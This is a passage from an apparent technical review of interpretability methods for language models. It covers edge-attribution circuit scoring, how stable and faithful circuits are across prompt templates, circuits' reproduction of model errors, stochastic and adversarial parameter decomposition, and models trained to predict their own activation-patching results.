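They give an example in which the two methods disagree. An activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 on three equal segments, and the output responds to it with a slope of 1, 0 and 1. Its conductance is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which equals the change in output that patching it would cause. Its EAP-IG score is the total change times the average slope, or 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 (about 1.11).

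A second activation changes by 1 on every segment, always with a slope of 1/3, so both methods give it a score of 1, which is also its true effect. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation higher even though it matters less. (The paper's own EAP-IG scores are three times too large because of a slip in the integral, but the order is the same.)

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches. Real models combine their branches nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't fully cover them. In the experiments, CEAP's circuits were more stable than EAP-IG's but not consistently more faithful.

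### Drawing new examples of the same task

Wu and colleagues tested stability in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. The tasks were verb agreement, name identification and choosing a later year to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13". From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000, found a circuit for each set and measured how much the circuits overlapped:

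overlap = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. CEAP's overlaps were higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, so some of the instability that earlier studies reported came from the scoring method rather than the model.

Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average when they resampled the dataset and by 0.799 when they rephrased the prompts. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' view that rephrasing is the harder problem. However, the two averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not rephrase the verb-agreement prompts. They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can look alike even if the circuits for individual prompts differ.

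The circuit found also depends on the analyst's choices. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combined scores and which replacement values it used, and the two resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.086. The circuits had just 10 and 28 edges, so a few edges can change the overlap a lot. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits obtained through different defensible choices more coarsely, by which band of layers is dominant. Even among circuits of the same size, the dominant band differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

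### One task, two groups of circuits

To study rephrasing, Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The prompts came from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns, names or years. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups.

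The circuits also depended on the template in the other cases, though for the year task most templates formed a continuum without clear boundaries. The comparison is harder to interpret for name identification in GPT-2 small, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's edges, were less faithful than Wu and colleagues required elsewhere.

They also tested how well a circuit found on one prompt works on another. Prompt 93 is "The senators like to watch television shows and", and its corrupted version is about a single senator. Prompt 858 is "The teachers the parent", and its corrupted version ends in "parents". The scores below come from GPT-2 small and give the probability of the correct kind of verb minus that of the wrong kind.

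| | Prompt 93 | Prompt 858 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The paper's caption labels this the name-identification task, while the text describes it as verb agreement. The text is right, since the prompts contain no names and the next word after each should be a verb. But the text also describes the goal as encouraging a plural verb, which is true only of prompt 93. "The teachers the parent" needs a singular verb, as in "The teachers the parent likes", so a score of −0.224 means the model favored plural verbs.

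The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164 of them, an overlap of 0.126. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 16, so the circuits are related. However, the first circuit was not enough to produce the right verb on prompt 858.

The figures Wu and colleagues report don't establish their conclusion that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. They leave out the score on the corrupted prompt, which is the score a circuit with no edges would produce. "The teachers the parents" calls for a plural verb, so that score is probably negative. If it is −0.224, the borrowed circuit recovered nothing and its faithfulness is 0. If it is −0.300, the circuit recovered 0.076 out of 0.420, a faithfulness of 0.18. The circuit pushed the model the wrong way only if the score is above −0.224. In all of these cases, the borrowed circuit failed on prompt 858, whereas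 prompt 858's circuit worked fairly well on prompt 93.

The noun that decides the verb is the last word of prompt 858, but in prompt 93 it comes six words before the end. In prompt 93, attention heads have to carry the information from "senators" to the last position, while in prompt 858 "parent" is already there. The study's templates vary in this way, so part of the low overlap may reflect a real difference in what the model has to compute. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

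### Sparse training

Sparse training forces most of a model's weights to be zero, and earlier work had found that this produces smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues tested whether it also makes a model use the same circuit for every template. They gave small models trained on Python code two tasks: closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". The table shows the average overlap between circuits for prompts from different templates, with each circuit containing about 5.2% of the edges.

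| Model | Quotation marks | else or elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between their circuits. But on quotation marks, even the sparsest model had less overlap than the dense one. The overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose as models became sparser, so the sparsest models may use the same few edges for many purposes. Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that sparsity merges the circuits for different templates.

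In all of these models, the templates' circuits overlap considerably more than two random circuits of this size would (about 0.03). "Different circuits" here means partly overlapping circuits, a much weaker finding than the near-zero overlap between the two groups in GPT-2 small.

### When the faithfulness ratio explodes

A circuit can be faithful on average but very unfaithful on some prompts. Wu and colleagues measure this with unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. For GPT-2 small and the template "The [nouns] from the [nouns]", they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over different prompts could not cause high unfaithfulness. Most circuits had low unfaithfulness, but the one for prompt 78 had an unfaithfulness of about 20. For the same prompt, a circuit with only 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, and at some larger sizes it rose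 as high as about 80.

They argue that such extremes are mostly harmless, because the faithfulness formula divides by the full model's effect, the difference between its scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. In this invented example, the circuit misses that effect by 0.1 on both prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's effect | 0.500 | 0.005 |
| Circuit's effect | 0.400 | 0.105 |
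| Gap | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Faithfulness | 0.8 | 21 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.2 | 20 |

The data fit this explanation. Unfaithfulness tended to be highest on prompts where the full model's effect was small, even though the gap itself tended to grow with the effect. This growth was less regular on the year task, where the gap rose and then fell as the effect increased.

Wu and colleagues also explain why small effects give poor ratios even when the circuit contains the prompt's most important edges. The conductance scores of all edges crossing from one side of the model to the other add up to the full model's effect. When the effect is larger, most of the increase comes from the highest-scoring edges and the rest change little, a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. For example, a circuit's edges might contribute 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the other edges contribute 0.1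 on both. The circuit then accounts for 90% of the effect on the first prompt and 50% on the second.

Selective scaling alone can't produce an unfaithfulness of 20, however. If all contributions were positive and added up, a circuit that left some out could miss at most the whole effect, so unfaithfulness couldn't exceed 1. The extreme values require contributions that cancel. For example, prompt B's value would result if the circuit contributed 0.105 and everything else contributed −0.1. The circuit would then be missing edges that almost completely offset the ones it kept. Its output may be close to the model's, but it is a misleading explanation of why the model's effect is small.

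A small gap also doesn't guarantee the same answer. If the full model favors plural verbs by 0.03 and the circuit favors singular verbs by 0.07, the gap is only 0.1, but the circuit gets the verb wrong. The ratio doesn't explain the failure on prompt 858, because 0.120 and −0.224 differ by 0.344 without any division.

For whole datasets, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, so that prompts like B can't dominate the score. But errors in opposite directions then cancel. The circuit's effects on A and B add up to 0.505, as do the full model's, so the circuit would get a perfect score of 1 even though it is off by 0.1 on each prompt. Reporting the average absolute gap as well would reveal these errors.

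### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. In their main test, GPT-2 small chose between the two names in each of 100,000 name-identification prompts and got 884 wrong. They then measured how often four circuits gave the same answer as the model when they set everything outside each circuit to its average value.

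| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, while Edge Pruning trains a switch for each edge. The hand-built circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 and agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. But on the prompts the model gets wrong, the circuit gives the right answer 85% of the time, so it reproduces fewer of the model's errors than choosing a name at random would.

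The rarity of errors can't be the only reason circuits reproduce them less well. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Another possible reason is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are close, where a small change can flip the choice. To allow for this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similar margin. This removed the gap for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with the model on 46.7% of the matched correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. It made little difference for name identification, where the hand-built circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

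Circuits often reproduce a model's errors poorly, but not always. In a four-layer model that fills in the documentation of Python functions, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

The errors that the hand-built circuit fails to reproduce in GPT-2 small depend partly on heads the circuit leaves out. Zhang, Geng and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit. On new prompts, this raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's errors and lowered it from 99.3% to 98.9% on its correct answers. Random additions of similar structure reached a median of 29.3% agreement on errors.

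The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and many of them depended on the object being given, which should be irrelevant. For example, the model completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read if the object had been a snack, and this restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Like feature B in the earlier example, these heads matter little on average but determine the answer on a few prompts.

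### Narrower tasks, or no single circuit?

If circuits depend on the template, researchers can study narrower groups of prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt by finding the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. On name identification, GPT-2 small's circuits split into two clusters, depending on whether the right answer was the first or the second name. Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller clusters that depended on the wording.

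The name-copying head L9H9 appears in both of GPT-2's clusters but receives different signals in each. It responds to a signal that marks the second item of a pair when the right answer comes second, and to more general cues about sentence structure when the right answer comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive at best, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on them.

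Averaging can hide such differences even when faithfulness is high. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that each contain 5% of the edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
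|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but 70% of its edges belong to only one of the two separate circuits. Measuring its faithfulness does not reveal that it combines two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as asking about the first box or the eighth. Of 136 pairs of variants, 86 had circuits that worked in only one direction, as with prompts 93 and 858. Another 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, and 7 had circuits that worked in neither. One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap.

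Their remedy is to group the examples by which edges matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs with no transfer, but for the other pairs the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method is promising where the mechanisms differ sharply, but it can't yet reliably divide up an ordinary task.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers every phrasing of a task, since people can phrase it in endless ways. This doesn't follow from the number of templates alone, because many templates can share a circuit. In GPT-2 small, 30 verb-agreement templates produced only two clearly separate groups. Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit also shows that one circuit can cover prompts that use different mechanisms, even if it doesn't explain them. Finding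 a circuit that covers every phrasing is difficult because nobody can tell from a sample of templates whether the next one will need edges that the circuit lacks.

Whether two prompts "use the same circuit" also depends on the size of the parts that make up the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports the share of each example's circuit made up of parts that appear in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLP blocks but 3.9% for circuits of individual neurons. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) likewise found that two styles of prompting shared, on average, 73% of the attention heads it links to each task.

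However, shared heads and blocks are weak evidence for a single mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks, again found with EAP-IG, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Parts that appear in every task's circuit will also appear in the circuit for every template. A head can also belong to two circuits but respond to different signals in each, as L9H9 does.

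Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have one circuit by definition, but this wouldn't help anyone predict how the model will handle a new prompt. Defining tasks more narrowly is more useful for now, if researchers test each circuit on templates they did not use to find it and check the model's errors separately. Even then, researchers need to know which group a new prompt belongs to before they can apply the right circuit, and Rai and colleagues leave that problem open.

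## Networks trained to predict what matters on each input

If a second network could predict which parts of a model matter on any new input, researchers wouldn't have to sort prompts into groups. One way to train such a network is parameter decomposition, which splits the model's weights into small parts and learns how much of each part is unnecessary at each token.

### Splitting a weight matrix

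A transformer's layers consist mainly of weight matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each matrix W as a sum of parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which measures how far the input points along one direction, v, and writes that amount of another direction, u, to the output. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, just as an SAE can have more features than the residual stream has dimensions.

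Suppose W turns the input (a₁, a₂) into (a₁ + a₂, 2a₂). It can be split into two parts, one with v₁ = (1, 1) and u₁ = (1, 0), and the other with v₂ = (0, 1) and u₂ = (0, 2). On the input (3, 2), the first part reads 5 and writes (5, 0), and the second reads 2 and writes (0, 4). Their sum is the correct output, (5, 4).

Many other splits would give the same sum. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) looks for one in which the model needs as few parts as possible on each input. It trains a second network along with the parts to predict a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each part at each token. Removing all or some of a part should leave the model's output unchanged if g is 0, but the whole part has to stay if g is 1.

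In SPD, each part had its own small predictor, which received only the amount that the part read from its input. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, point out that a part may read the same amount from both occurrences of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", although the second probably matters more for the next word. They therefore let the predictor use information from other tokens.

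A later version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses one large predictor for all parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built it as an eight-layer transformer that receives the inputs to every matrix at every token, including later tokens. The dimensions they list imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model they studied. One pass through it predicts the importance of every part at every token, whereas exact ablation would need a separate run for each part.

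### Masks and penalties

No one can label the true importances in advance, so the predictor learns from the effects of ablations. For each part at each token, SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the part by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

The mask always lies between g and 1. In the example above, let g be 1 for the first part and 0.2 for the second, and let r be 0.5 for both. The first mask is 1, and the second is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The matrix now gives (5, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 4) = (5, 2.4) instead of (5, 4).

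The model then finishes its computation, usually with other matrices masked too. The reconstruction loss measures the difference between its predictions and the original model's, using KL divergence for language models. If the change from 4 to 2.4 alters the predictions, training can raise the second part's importance. It can also change the parts themselves, so that the second no longer contains anything needed for this token.

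Setting every g to 1 would make the reconstruction perfect without showing which parts matter, so a second loss penalises importance by adding up gᵖ over all parts and tokens. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 receives 25% of the penalty for an importance of 1 when p is 2, but 76% when p is 0.4, so the loss discourages intermediate values more strongly late in training.

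VPD also penalises parts that are important often. Without this penalty, training has no reason to separate two unrelated functions that happen to share a part. If s is the sum of gᵖ for one part over all tokens in a batch, the extra penalty is proportional to

s · log₂(1 + s)

A part that is fully important on 100 tokens has a penalty of 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. Two parts that are each important on 50 of those tokens have a combined penalty of about 567. The ordinary importance penalty is 100 in both cases.

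The sum of the parts never matches the original matrix exactly. VPD treats the remainder as one more part, gives it an importance of 0 and trains it to be small.

VPD differs from SPD mainly in how it chooses r. Random draws seldom produce the most damaging combination of masks, so VPD also uses an adversary, a search procedure that adjusts the r values to maximize the reconstruction loss. VPD trains on both random and adversarial masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, the adversary could later find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

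### Importance and ablation effects can disagree

Learned importance is a stricter test than ablating one part alone, because the output must also stay the same when other unimportant parts are removed at the same time. The earlier toy circuits and a circuit whose two inputs cancel show the difference. In each, a and b both equal 1.

| Circuit | Effect of a | Effect of b | Importance required |
|---|---|---|---|
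| Gate: ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 for both |
| Redundant pair: min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | a total of at least 1 |
| Cancelling pair: a − b | 1 | −1 | 1 for both |

Ablating one input at a time does not detect the redundant pair. Learned importance values must reflect it, because removing both inputs changes the output from 1 to 0. But the condition holds if a has an importance of 1 and b has 0, the reverse, or if both have 0.5. With p at 0.4, the total penalty is 1.52 for two values of 0.5, but only 1 for a 1 and a 0. Training therefore favours giving one input high importance and the other low importance, even though they do exactly the same thing.

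The cancelling pair shows that two parts can both be fully important although together they contribute nothing. Importance also has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether a part helps or hurts the right answer. A value of 1 means only that training could not find a way to ablate the part without an unacceptable change in the predictions, and the part's effect need not be large. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their values are mostly close to 0 or 1, whereas real effects vary continuously.

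### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. At the end of training, 9,972 parts were in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. They also used one of the parts to edit the model by hand.

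At a typical token, about 205 parts had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of those in use. The number per layer ranged from 19 in the second to 92 in the last. An average part therefore matters at about one token in fifty, but some matter at nearly every token, including two that together direct attention to the previous token. A LessWrong post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token.

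The importance of other parts depends on context. One part in the third layer is important mainly on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its importance is 1 on "do" and on the first "like", but 0 on the second "like", which isn't a verb. Its activation follows the same pattern here, at 12.7 and 19.1 on the two verbs and 2.9 on the second "like". But Bushnaq and colleagues note that a part can activate strongly and still have little importance, because later parts suppress its output.

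The figure of 205 depends partly on the penalties, since a weaker penalty would leave more parts with an importance above zero. The drop in the model's performance without the other parts is therefore just as informative. The table gives the loss under different masks, and its last column shows how far through its original training the model was when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of original training |
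|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts kept, remainder removed | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Parts with g above 0 kept, all others removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| g itself as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Parts with g above 0.5 kept, all others removed | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, which means the actual next token typically gets about a fifth less probability. Also keeping the parts with zero importance removes nearly all of this increase. So these parts together contribute to the predictions, even though the predictor gives each of them an importance of 0 at the tokens where it is removed.

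The importances also depend on the decomposition, much as a feature's effects depend on the SAE. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds, a part's best match in another run had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The read and write directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5. For transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation, the figure was 0.81 with their usual training and 0.44 when they were trained on the model's final output, as VPD is. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. If it doesn't, a part's importance on an input is specific to one of several possible decompositions.

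### Searching for harmful combinations

Random masks test a typical case. To test a worse one, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a fresh adversary on 128 passages of 512 tokens and varied how many steps it had to search for harmful masks. The adversary could lower each mask only as far as the part's importance, so it couldn't lower the mask of a part with an importance of 1.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original model |
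|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all of the model's 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary had made the model much worse than uniform guessing without removing anything the predictor had labeled essential.

The model can therefore usually do without a part labelled unimportant, whether it is removed alone or in a random combination, but the label doesn't guarantee that every combination of such parts is safe to remove. The adversary had to use the same r values for all 128 passages and could not tailor them to each text. The damage is therefore less likely to be a quirk of a few inputs, although the adversary still had tens of thousands of values to adjust.

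A search for a small circuit can exploit the same weakness by accident. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction, once with random and adversarial masks and once using the importances themselves as masks. The last three columns show the probability of "her" under each kind of mask.

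| Training | Parts kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Importances as masks only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts form two simple paths, one that carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and one that responds to the verb. They also work for "The lady lost her crown". Anyone who tested the circuit only by removing everything else would probably conclude that it explains the prediction.

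But the six parts predict "her" more confidently than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the small circuit leaves out parts that support other predictions, and adversarial masks can restore these parts without whatever normally suppresses them. Using random masks instead of an adversary didn't help much. It produced a 14-part circuit, in which adversarial masks also reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

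The larger circuit doesn't match the model exactly either, since it raises the probability of "her" from the model's 0.586 to 1.000. This is partly because training rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the model. Direct ablations confirm that some of the parts matter. Removing a part in the last layer that carries the femaleness of "princess" changes the model's top prediction to "his". On a prompt where the model has to close an angle bracket, removing either of two parts lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on which one was removed, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

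The LessWrong post concludes that these results cast doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, because few of them use an adversary. The princess example supports this for methods that search for the smallest set of parts that can produce an answer. How far the example applies to circuits found by scoring edges is less clear, because researchers choose those edges by estimated effect rather than by searching for a small set that works.

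### Merging explanations of different inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues care about combinations of ablations that nobody would normally try mainly because they think explanations of single inputs should add up to an explanation of the model. They give a counterexample in which the explanation of each input looks perfect, but together the explanations fail to explain the model.

Suppose someone makes up a separate part for every input in the dataset. Each part is a complete set of weights that gives the right output on its own input, and it has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One further part, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the sum equal the real weights. This decomposition reproduces every output using only one part on each input, but it is just a lookup table that can be made without examining how the model works.

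A model with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, illustrates the problem. For the inputs 1 and 3, the lookup table has two parts, each equal to 2, and a remainder of −2, which together add up to the model's weight. The table shows the output for input 1, where only the first part is supposed to matter.

| Parts kept | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| The first part only | 2 | 2 |
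| The first and second parts | 4 | 4 |
| The first part and the remainder | 0 | 0 |

The decomposition passes if we remove none or all of the unimportant parts, but fails if we remove only some of them. This is why VPD requires the model to still work when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed. The correct decomposition has one part, equal to 2, which is important on both inputs.

The requirement also allows researchers to merge explanations. Let S₁ be the set of parts that matter on input x₁, and S₂ the set that matters on x₂. If any combination of the other parts is removable, the model should give nearly the same outputs with the two sets combined:

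f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂)

This holds because every part that S₂ adds is unimportant on x₁, so including those parts should not change the output. The lookup table also fails this test, since combining its two parts gives outputs of 4 and 12 instead of 2 and 6.

A merged set avoids the problem global scores have with rare effects. Feature B in the earlier example would stay in any merged set that covers at least one of its ten important inputs. But merged sets grow as they cover more inputs. For "The prince lost his crown", Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. The merged circuit therefore has 150 + 160 − 95 = 215 parts. With enough varied text, it would include almost all of the 9,972 parts in use and would no longer be a short description.

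### How much robustness is enough

Requiring the model to keep working under every possible combination of removals would be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues describe models that store more circuits than they have neurons, so each unused circuit adds a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each change a logit by either 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their sum is typically only about 0.1, because most of the noise cancels. An adversary that removes every part with a negative contribution leaves a total of about 5, which could easily change the answer, but it would be odd to call all 10,000 parts important for that reason.

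Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs. They suggest considering which ablations people are likely to perform and which inputs they care about. For example, someone might remove the parts that matter in texts about biology and want the model to behave normally on everything else. This choice of parts is unlikely to be correlated with the noise on an unrelated text, so a failure found only after hundreds of steps of deliberate search may not matter.

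That is reasonable when a person chooses the parts for reasons unrelated to the noise, but less reassuring when an optimisation procedure chooses them, as happened with the six-part princess circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues are also unsure whether their present decomposition is robust enough for merging explanations, though they expect that better training could make it considerably more so.

### Larger models

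SPD was first tested on toy models in which the right answer was known. Christensen and Smith moved towards real models by applying it to GPT-2 small, but on only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. The decomposition used 96 parts. Suppressing one or two of them made the model less likely to name the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. Christensen and Smith also warn that counting important parts can be misleading. If every part that controls an attention head's focus is unimportant, the head spreads its attention evenly instead of switching off, so the model may still be using it.

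Later results are less encouraging than the LessWrong post, which describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for use at scale. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which a part was important and one text from a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 37% of the time for parts from GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20%. Removing VPD parts chosen for their effect on one SAE feature was no more selective than removing random parts.

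Cao and colleagues compared VPD with their own method, which scored between 57% and 68% on the same three matrices. They also decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model and warn that several settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model. VPD may therefore still work on large models, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

The rival method ties each part to a learned feature and switches the part on whenever that feature is active. It then trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix, without requiring that the other parts be removable in any combination. The model's final prediction may not need a part that is "on" in this sense, and explanations of different inputs are not guaranteed to merge.

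### Models trained to predict their own patching results

Another approach is to ask a language model what an intervention would do. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to predict the results of activation patching, including patching on the same model as it was before fine-tuning.

They took pairs of factual prompts from an existing dataset, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and added the same list of possible answers to both. In each experiment, they replaced the activations at one token of the first prompt, across a block of eight or nine layers, with the average of the corresponding activations from the second prompt. They recorded whether the model's top answer changed and what it became.

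The model making the prediction, called the explainer, receives the first prompt, the token, the layers and the replacement vector. The vector takes the place of a word in the question. The explainer has to answer in a sentence, for example that the output would change to "Italy". An answer counts as an exact match only if it correctly states both whether the output changes and what the output is.

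| Model being patched | Explainer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, without the replacement vector | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, without the replacement vector | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% |

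Training helps, and each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects to this kind of conclusion, arguing that a model has an advantage simply because it already works in its own representational space, while a different model first has to learn a translation.

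Translation can't explain the whole gap. Without the replacement vector, Qwen has nothing to translate, yet it still predicts its own results better than Llama does with the vector. Qwen may be better at predicting its own ordinary answers, which are the right response whenever patching changes nothing.

The untrained models are also a weak baseline. Li and colleagues aimed for an even split between patches that changed the answer and patches that didn't. With an even split, a rule that always predicted the model's unpatched answer would score about 50%. Qwen's 64% beats that, but by much less than it beats the untrained model.

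The bigger question is whether the explainer works out what matters on a particular input or learns which tokens and layers usually matter. Li and colleagues balanced their data to prevent the second strategy, but only partly succeeded. In Llama's training data, patching the original answer in the list of options changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases in layers 8 to 15, but in only 16 of 149 cases in the last eight layers. An explainer could predict most of these results from the position and layer alone. Leaving out the replacement vector made predictions only slightly worse, which suggests that the explainers rely heavily on such patterns across groups of patches.

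The predictions are also coarse, covering only large blocks of layers, short factual prompts and changes in the top answer. Predicting the effect of a single patch doesn't save computation, since the explainer is as large as the model, needs the same replacement vector and has to write a sentence. But the predictions are easy to check, because one run of the patched model shows whether each one is right. A single run can't check a VPD importance of 0, because that is a prediction about every combination of the unimportant parts. Li and colleagues recommend confirming a model's explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

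## Connection weights scored over a whole corpus

Importance predictors and explainer models must make a new prediction for every input. A model's weights are the same on every input, so researchers have tried to use them to draw a single diagram of how strongly its features affect one another.

### Attribution graphs

MLP blocks make such a diagram hard to draw. The effect of an SAE feature before an MLP block on a feature after it depends on the neurons in between, whose state changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one input may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

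Their solution is to replace the MLP block with a transcoder, which reads the block's input and imitates its output using a few active features. Each feature s has an encoder direction eₛ that it reads and a decoder direction dₛ that it writes. Since the residual stream is a sum, the direct contribution of s to the input of a later feature t at the same token is

contribution = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

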